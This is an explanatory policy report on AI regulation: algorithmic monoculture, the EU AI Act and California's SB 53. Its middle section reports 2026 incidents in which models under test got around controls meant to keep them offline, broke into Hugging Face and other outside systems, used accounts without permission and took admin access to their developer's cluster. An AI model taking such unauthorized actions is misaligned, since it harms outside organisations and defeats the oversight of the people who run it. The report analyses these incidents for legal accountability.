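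A harder problem arises when many employers use the same model. Suppose that 10,000 qualified people apply to the same ten employers, and that each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so it will almost certainly happen to nobody. If all ten employers use the same model in the same way, they all reject the same 1,000 people.

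In both cases, each employer makes 1,000 mistakes, for a total of 10,000. If the mistakes are independent, about 6,500 people are wrongly rejected at least once, and most of them still have plenty of other chances. If the employers share a model, 1,000 people are wrongly rejected by all ten employers and the other 9,000 by none. An inspector who checks the employers one at a time would find a 10% error rate at each of them in either case, and so couldn't tell the two apart.

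Real employers will fall between fully shared and fully independent mistakes, because they add their own data, set different cut-offs and sometimes let a recruiter overrule the software. But partly shared mistakes can cause most of the harm. If half of each employer's mistakes come from a common flaw and the rest are independent, about 5% of applicants are still rejected everywhere. Assuming complete independence, however, makes hiring without AI look better than it is. Human recruiters share prejudices too, and many are suspicious of a gap in a CV.

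Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with a field planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that it can hurt employers as well as applicants. Two firms that share an accurate algorithm may hire worse people than if each relied on its own, less accurate judgement, because with separate judgements the second firm may spot a good candidate whom the first underrated. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary rejection by one employer may not wrong anybody very much, but that the same arbitrary rule applied across a whole sector deprives people of opportunities they ought to have.

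Measurements give this worry some support. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that systems trained on the same data reliably concentrated their failures on the same people. When systems shared only an underlying general model, the results were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups et al., 2023) examined commercial systems and found cases that every available product got wrong. Improvements to individual products rarely made those cases less common.

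Buying from different suppliers may help less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Answering test questions differs from screening job applications, but these results make it unwise to assume that models from different suppliers will make independent errors.

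A use-based law could still deal with shared mistakes if it made somebody responsible for looking for them across employers. A regulator could send the same set of test applications to every widely used tool and count how many qualified applicants are rejected by all of them. EU financial law already has something similar. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, supervisors can designate a technology company as a critical supplier to the financial sector and oversee it directly, because a failure there could affect many banks at once.

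### Small harms that add up

The AI Act's light treatment of low-risk uses makes sense if the harms stay small and separate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 200 uses of AI has a 0.5% chance per year of contributing to a serious social failure. Regulators who ignore every risk below 1% would ignore all 200, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is 63%.

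*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a more troubling version, in which the harms also make each other worse. The paper contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an *accumulative* one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it collapses after a shock it could once have survived. The disruptions in the scenario include manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, loss of trust and economic upheaval. Ethics researchers have studied most of these for years without considering extinction.

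Separate problems could interact. Suppose voice-cloning software makes people doubt telephone calls, automated news sites make them doubt what they read, and companies replace experienced staff with AI agents that nobody fully understands. A cyberattack then cuts off the electricity. People ignore the official warnings because they look fake, and too few engineers remember how to restart the power system by hand. An inspector who examined each earlier decision alone might have found most of them reasonable.

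The evidence for a collapse of this kind is weak. The separate harms are real, but nobody has measured how they interact or found the point at which a society would stop recovering from them. The benefits of AI can accumulate too. If defenders use it to repair thousands of programs, the electricity supply may become harder to attack. Kasirzadeh offers the idea as a hypothesis about how a catastrophe could happen, and gives no probability for legislators to use.

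More modest versions of the argument are easier to defend. A slight political slant in a popular chatbot might change the vote of only one user in a thousand, but if 50 million of its users vote, that is 50,000 votes, which could decide a close election. The EU's high-risk list includes systems *intended* to influence votes, but not a chatbot with an unintended slant. Real Instituto Elcano thinks personalized persuasion falls into a gap between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and doubts that telling people they are talking to a machine does much to protect them.

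That analysis suggests using the regular reviews of Annex III to fill such gaps. Reviews can help, but the Commission can add uses only within the eight areas already on the list. The Digital Services Act offers a more promising method. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks such as those to elections and public debate, even if no single post is dangerous. Regulators can therefore address some accumulated harm by counting users, without having to judge how capable the underlying model is.

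### Which failures could better drafting fix?

One way to tell a bad rule from a bad approach is to imagine that lawmakers can freely change the list of uses and the duties, but the law can still apply only when someone offers or uses a system for a particular purpose.

Better use-based rules could address some of the problems critics have found. They could largely solve the problem of the general chatbot, as the Commission's draft shows, although the draft could impose a heavy burden on a product that people mostly use for harmless things. They could also do a lot about inherited flaws by requiring suppliers to share information and firms to test again whenever the underlying model changes. No single employer can see the hiring mistakes it shares with others, but a hiring law can order a regulator to test the whole market.

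Use-based rules are inherently inadequate for dangerous abilities that nobody planned, at least when the harm would be severe and hard to reverse. Until someone uses a new model to break into a network, there is no harmful use for a rule to cover, and afterwards the damage may be done. A duty to look for such abilities in advance has to be tied to something other than use, such as the model or the company that made it. Use-based rules are also inadequate against criminals who use a published model to cause such harm, because the law's last chance to reach a willing and identifiable supplier is before publication. For smaller and more reversible crimes, punishing the use is often enough. Rules for models may not work better in practice, since thieves and foreign developers can ignore those too.

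A law that judges uses only one at a time, as Annex III does, misses harm that accumulates across many users or products. Lawmakers could add a threshold for the number of users without regulating the models themselves, but that would catch the slanted chatbot more easily than two hundred small products that interact. The case for acting now is also weaker for accumulated harm than for hacking. In tests, a model broke into a well-protected network in all twelve attempts, while a collapse from accumulated small harms is still hypothetical.

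## Do the rules cover harm that occurs before a model is released?

A developer has to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and in 2026 several of those tests harmed outsiders. In the most serious case, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Lawyers disagree about how far the EU AI Act covers such incidents, because it exempts most research and testing before release. A California law explicitly covers developers' internal use of their models but requires incident reports only in a narrow range of cases.

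### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, looked for the answers elsewhere, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to do this, and some of the agents noted in their reasoning that it was probably unauthorized.

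Most of the activity came from Internal Model 1 (IM1), a research model that OpenAI (2026) described in an update to its first disclosure as a prototype it had never intended to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Sol's role was smaller, but it makes a big difference to the legal argument.

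Casovan writes in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that Hugging Face reported the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The models also used four accounts on other online services without permission and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

The models were more dangerous in this test than they would have been as products. OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards included in its customers' versions so that it could measure the models' full ability. It later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A law that applies only from release may therefore not cover the period when a model has the fewest safeguards.

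### Similar cases at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which found three incidents affecting three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model broke into a real company's database. Another published malicious software, which 15 real systems installed. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

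In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. In July it had blamed mainly the test set-up, but by September it considered the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents.

A duty to report incidents would not have revealed the January case any sooner, because Anthropic didn't know about it. To detect such cases sooner, a developer also has to monitor its tests as they run. OpenAI estimates that a monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

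Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August and The Indian Express in September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet while the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing it. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A rule that applied only to tests by the developer would not cover such a case.

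Some incidents happened outside formal tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a data restriction. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

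### The three provisions in dispute

The European argument is mostly about three parts of the AI Act:

- *Article 2(8)* exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service.
- *Article 2(6)* exempts systems and models that a provider has built specifically for scientific research and uses for nothing else.
- *Article 55(1)(c)* requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the deadline, which is "without undue delay".

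The exemption in Article 2(8) does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. A firm's trial of its recruitment tool on live applications fits this definition well. The July case does not fit it, even though Hugging Face's servers were real, because the model left a closed test against its developer's wishes.

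Article 2(6) probably doesn't help OpenAI much, even though the company called IM1 a research model. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) points out that the Act separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research without defining either. He looks for guidance in EU chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes improving a production process in a full-scale factory.

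Applied to AI, this comparison would exempt a small model that researchers had made deceptive in order to study deception, but not a model built to improve the training of future products. IM1 was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is hard to describe as a small laboratory experiment. Pistillo admits that scale is an imperfect test, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and is still used for pure science. Purpose can also be unclear, because a discovery made out of curiosity may be used in next year's product.

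### Competing readings of the Act

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts the activity because the model was unreleased and the test was internal, and Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters therefore finds no clear channel for reporting the case to the AI Office. He considers the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

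Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and wrote before the July incident, thinks the Act covers a good deal of what happens inside a company. His main argument has three steps:

1. The Act applies to a provider that puts a *system* into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU.
2. For general-purpose *models*, the Act refers only to placing them on the market. But under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
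3. Companies usually do this when they use a model internally, since a model needs software and access to tools to do much useful work.

On this reading, a company that gives its engineers an AI coding agent can have duties under the Act for the underlying model, even if it never sells the model. Testing before internal deployment is arguably still exempt.

Recital 97 also contains the best argument against Pistillo. It excludes a provider's own model from the duties if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could try to describe its coding agent this way, but that would not be very convincing if the agent writes code for products the company sells. Another difficulty is that a system used only by engineers in California may not be in service in the EU. Pistillo suggests that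 the Act could still apply if the company's European staff use the system's output.

A third reading relies on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, signatories should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. They should continue to develop or use a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. This clearly covers early work on a model that the company later sells, but it is less clear how the Code applies to a prototype that will never be sold.

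The answer may depend on what counts as one model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a model's lifecycle starts at its large pre-training run, the first and usually longest stage of training. Anything the provider later develops from that run counts as the same model. IM1 and GPT-5.6 Sol are similar in scale, but that doesn't establish whether they came from the same run. If they did, they could legally be two versions of a model that was already on the market.

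The readings have different consequences for the two OpenAI models:

| Reading | IM1, never released | GPT-5.6 Sol, already released |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release is exempt | No clear duty to report | Exemption no longer applies |
| Internal deployment is covered, but earlier testing is not | Exempt if OpenAI only tested it; probably covered if staff in the EU also used it for their work | Covered |
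| Duties last for the model's whole lifecycle | Covered if it counts as a version of a released model | Covered, including during tests |

Sol's involvement is a strong reason to think that Article 55(1)(c) applied in July. If IM1 had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker. Küsters treats the case as one about an unreleased model and doesn't discuss Sol's part. In October, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concluded that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones might not be.

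### How serious is a serious incident?

Even if the Act covers a model, its provider has to report only serious incidents. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
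- serious harm to property or the environment

None of these obviously describes the theft of test answers and credentials from a technology company. If the stolen data had included personal information, a breach of data protection law might qualify. Hugging Face could also argue that compromised servers are damaged property. But the definition seems to have been written for accidents in hospitals and power stations. A break-in can reveal a very dangerous ability without doing much damage.

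Two other OpenAI incidents show that the reporting threshold is uncertain. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, although the AI Office knew about it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI did file a serious-incident report about a hijacked German wiki, though The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* classes that case as a misalignment incident that caused no damage.

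### Has the Commission taken a position?

The Commission has acted on the July incidents, but it does not appear to have taken a public position on what Article 2(8) means. On 31 July its officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the incidents before going public, the Reuters journalist Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials left open whether they would follow up more formally. Küsters wrote in August that the Commission had not yet addressed how the AI Office could investigate incidents in testing.

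Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. His account and the Commission's can both be true, because the companies could have briefed Commission officials privately without telling Parliament. Such a briefing wouldn't show that the companies were legally required to give one.

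In October the AI Office, which had gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, sent both companies formal requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, presented the requests as enforcement of the Act. The Commission evidently thinks it may ask about these incidents. But both companies also sell models in the EU, so the Commission can ask about their safety practices without deciding whether the Act covers an unreleased prototype.

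Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Constantin (2026) reported on 17 October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers were contesting whether it does.

### Internal use under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, avoids part of this dispute by explicitly addressing internal use. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest duties apply to those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million. The law has both a model-based trigger and an entity-based one, and neither depends on release.

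The law defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a listed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. The risk can come from developing, storing, using or deploying the model, so a risk from a laboratory test can count.

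A large developer must publish and follow a written framework for managing catastrophic risks, including, as Pistillo notes, risks from the "internal use" of its models. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it reports to the office. The state can therefore learn about a danger before an accident, but it relies heavily on the developer's own assessment. The law also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, which is useful when nobody outside the company can see what is happening.

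Discovering a *critical safety incident* triggers a separate reporting duty. A frontier developer has 15 days to report the incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law lists involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, and the July break-in was far less serious than those.

One item on the list requires no injury and covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour are excepted. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception might not apply. A regulator would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, and breaking into another company's servers is not enough to prove that.

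California's law is clearer than the AI Act about risk from internal use, but it is not obviously better at getting companies to report a case like July's. The AI Act may require companies to report smaller incidents than California's law does, if it covers the model at all.

### Why internal deployment matters without an accident

A company's staff often use a model long before customers do. Pistillo cites GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months before releasing it. A rule that applied only from release would have missed those six months, and would never cover a model the company kept for itself. Developers may have good commercial reasons to keep their best model private for a while, especially if it helps them build the next one.

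*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, discusses two dangers. The first, which Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine, is that a misaligned model helps to build its successors and passes on its flaws. Staff might not notice if they had also used the model to check the results. The second is a concentration of power. A company whose AI was rapidly improving itself could gain a large economic or political advantage before governments knew the technology existed.

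The evidence for these scenarios is much weaker than the evidence for accidents in testing. Nobody has shown that a misaligned model has corrupted its successors. But some conditions for the first scenario already exist. Companies use AI to write their software, and in July OpenAI's models gained administrator access to part of the company's own research infrastructure. The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories are also asked to describe how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

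Harm before release also matters to people who care about present harms. A developer might use an unreleased model to rank its own job applicants. Those applicants could face the same bias as applicants elsewhere, but there would be no outside customer to find it. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, they can cover a provider's own use, so in this case it works better to apply rules based on a system's intended purpose than on its release.

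### The case for exempting research

There are good reasons not to regulate most research. Developers often can't tell what a new model can do until they test it, so a law requiring a full safety case before the first test would be circular. Anthropic says it tests models before release "precisely because we don't yet know" what they can do. If testing brought heavy legal duties, some companies might test less and release models they understood less well.

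Some useful experiments also require deliberately unsafe models. Pistillo describes researchers who trained models with hidden objectives or concealed triggers to test whether auditors could find the objectives or safety training could remove the triggers. These models would fail any rule that required models to be safe. A university group that makes one on a small budget shouldn't need the same paperwork as a company that sells a model to millions of people.

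Other laws still apply during research. A developer may be liable if its test damages someone else's computers, even if the AI Act exempts the test. Companies may also be more open when disclosure is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic published a lot about their failures in 2026, and their lawyers might have advised them to write less if every detail could have led to a fine. According to act legal, the Commission has tried to reduce the fear of reporting by clarifying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

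These arguments are much stronger for an experiment that stays in the laboratory than for one that harms strangers. The chemicals rules that Pistillo uses as a comparison regulate researchers more lightly partly because they work under controlled conditions. A model inside another company's servers is no longer under controlled conditions. Voluntary disclosure is also least reliable when the news is most embarrassing, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into learned of it only because Anthropic told them.

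Küsters points out that independent aviation accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft. As a compromise, an equivalent rule for AI could leave developers free to run experiments but require them to promptly report any that affect outsiders. Küsters suggests that the Commission could set this up through the Code of Practice, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. But neither a voluntary code nor guidance can override Article 2(8), so if his reading of the exemption is right, a binding duty for unreleased models would probably require an amendment to the Act.

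## What rules have been added for general-purpose models?

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not include the duties that lawyers argued over after the break-in at Hugging Face. Lawmakers added them during three years of negotiation. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most advanced models, while the US Congress has debated several bills without agreeing on one.

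### How the AI Act got a chapter on general-purpose models

In the Commission's proposal, the main duties depended on whether a system had a high-risk use. A company that trained a general-purpose model and sold access to it would have had very few duties unless it adapted the model for a high-risk use itself. A small firm that turned the same model into a hiring tool would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements.

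The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, began to change this before ChatGPT existed. It introduced language on general-purpose AI during 2022, as Tech Policy Press' *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* recounts, and settled its position on 6 December, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The Council's draft gave the original developers some duties but left the Commission to work out the details. It also made a large exception, which let developers avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had good reason to expect misuse.

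ChatGPT made the subject urgent. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that went further than the Council's and included rules for *foundation models*, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have had to look for risks and to test and document their models, whatever products used them. They could then have corrected problems such as biased language early, instead of leaving them to every company that built on the model.

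The hardest negotiations came that autumn. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed, in a joint paper seen by Reuters, that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The governments argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. This is a respectable argument for use-based regulation, but they also had an economic interest, since France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were trying to catch up with American developers. Gstrein and colleagues also list Spain among the countries that resisted Parliament's position.

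The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council followed in May. The final Act drops the term "foundation model" and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which sets basic duties for all of them and further duties for those with systemic risk. The three governments didn't get pure self-regulation, but most developers got much lighter duties than Parliament had wanted, and companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply.

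### The ethics researchers who wanted rules for models

In April 2023, shortly after Timnit Gebru replied to the pause letter, she and other well-known ethics researchers asked the EU to regulate general-purpose AI directly. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) argued in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* that some harms come from choices developers make before anyone builds a product. A model can produce hate speech about minorities, or repeat phone numbers and medical documents from its training data, whatever a customer later uses it for. More than 50 people and institutions signed in support, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group that helped lead the work.

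The policy brief particularly criticized the Council's exception because a company could write one sentence forbidding high-risk uses and leave all the responsibility to smaller firms, which can't inspect the training data and have less money for testing. Gebru, Hanna and colleagues compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which rarely succeed in telling people what happens to their data. They also warned lawmakers not to write particular benchmarks into the law. A face-recognition model can score well on average and still do much worse on minorities, so a discriminatory model could pass a narrow test.

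The brief's signatories went too far in claiming that these harms can only be addressed in the model. A company that builds a chatbot can filter out phone numbers, and the maker of a hiring tool can test it for bias. However, a filter in one product doesn't protect anyone from the next product built on the same model. There is a good case for making the original developer partly responsible, which the signatories wanted in addition to rules for particular uses.

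The Future of Life Institute (2023), which had organised the pause letter, also wanted the Act to cover a broad range of systems, including those that could create dangerous chemicals or plan over long periods. The ethics researchers' brief called for a definition broad enough to include image recognition and statistical models that predict health risks from hospital data, but it did not mention dangerous chemicals or long-term planning.

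Safety and ethics researchers therefore had different reasons for regulating general-purpose models, but some of the most prominent people in both fields supported doing so. Use-based regulation should not be treated as the policy of AI ethics, or model-based regulation as the policy of AI safety. In 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy defended a purely use-based law more firmly than Gebru did.

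### Duties for all general-purpose models

To count as general-purpose under the AI Act, a model must display "significant generality", which is vague. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a more practical test, based on the Commission's 2025 guidelines. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A face-recognition model would not meet this test, so the Act's rules for general-purpose models cover less than the 2023 brief asked for.

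Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider of a general-purpose model has to do four things:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the authorities on request
- tell companies that build on the model enough about its capabilities and limitations for them to meet their own legal duties
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
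- publish a summary of the content it used for training

The second duty should help the software firm that built an applicant-ranking tool on another company's model, because it gives the firm a right to information about the model's known limitations. But the supplier may never have checked how the model treats career breaks, and it can also protect its trade secrets.

Developers who publish a model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, which nobody can reliably reconstruct from the parameters.

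None of these duties requires a model to be safe or fair, so a provider could write excellent documentation for a badly biased model and still comply with Article 53.

### When does a model have systemic risk?

The stricter duties apply to models with "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the list of models can change as the technology improves. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission has estimated that training a model of this size costs tens of millions of euros.

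A provider can dispute the result. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it.
2. The provider may argue in the notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the Commission finds the argument unconvincing, it rejects it and the stricter duties apply.

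Technology's Legal Edge (2025), describing the Commission's guidelines, explains that the argument has to be about what the model can do. Suppose a company trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but used poor data, so the model is no better than those trained with a tenth as much compute. The company could submit test results to show this. The argument would presumably fail if the model matched the best in the world and the company only promised to sell it for writing advertisements. Accepting an argument based only on intended purpose would bring back the weakness of use-based rules.

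The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent experts. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law as computers and training methods improve, but it was still 10²⁵ in the text as amended in July 2026.

Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by *adversarial testing* (deliberately trying to make a model do harmful things). According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), they must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These risks are large-scale harms that include incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks,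 manipulation of people and damage to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

These duties partly cover abilities nobody planned, which use-based rules can miss. If a model crosses the threshold, its provider has to look for hacking ability even if it sells the model only as a writing assistant. Lawyers still dispute how far these duties apply before release.

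### How to estimate training compute

For a typical language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A *token* is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so the total is roughly six operations per parameter per token.

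Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

| Threshold | Where it applies | Effect | The example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU guidelines | Probably a general-purpose model | 360 times the threshold |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumed to have systemic risk | 3.6 times the threshold |
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | California and New York | A frontier model | 36% of the threshold |

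The developer would have to notify the European Commission about this model, but wouldn't become a frontier developer in California by training it, however high its revenue. A model of the same size would have to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the Californian threshold.

Someone can check the estimate against the hardware. Suppose the developer used 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and kept them 40% busy on average. Together they would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second and finish training in about 65 days. If the developer reported running the same chips for six months, it would need to explain the difference.

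The formula needs adjusting for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the example model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Both the EU and California also count computation used for fine-tuning after the initial training run, and the EU counts computation used to generate artificial training data.

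A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance, so it can usually make this estimate before training begins, when it can't yet test what the finished model will be able to do. The early estimate also allows the EU to ask for a notification as soon as a provider knows that a model will cross the threshold.

### The Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives few details about how. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides many of them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, a company describes in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, tests its models accordingly and sends the AI Office a report on each new model before releasing it.

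Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act until an official European standard replaces it. Companies that don't sign have to show their compliance by some other adequate means, and according to Euronews (2025), the Commission has said that they can expect more scrutiny. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers of advanced models have signed.

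The arrangement resembles what France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023, except that legal duties and fines back it. The Code is easier to update than the Act, which is useful when test methods change every few months. But each company decides a good deal for itself, including how much risk is acceptable and, for some kinds of harm, whether to assess the risk at all.

### Enforcement since August 2026

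The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, get access to a model for testing and require a provider to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In serious cases the Commission can restrict the sale of a model or have the model withdrawn or recalled.

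The AI Office prefers to discuss problems with a provider in "technical compliance dialogues" before using any of these powers. It held such talks during the year before enforcement began.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers and saw the process from their side. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their stricter duties. Mills (2026) dates the requests to 1 September in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* and puts the number of companies at more than 30. Both are probably describing the same round.

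The Commission's tone sharpened after the summer's break-ins. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalling models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

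On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Staff numbers limit what the AI Office can do. Its two units responsible for compliance and for the risks of the most advanced models employed 71 people in mid-2026, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them. That may be enough people to read documents from 30 companies, but testing their models thoroughly is much more work.

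In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups and researchers such as Stuart Russell made a related complaint that the most demanding duties depend on what providers say about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and test results. The arithmetic in the hardware check above is easy, but verification is difficult because an inspector would need reliable records of the chips and how long they ran.

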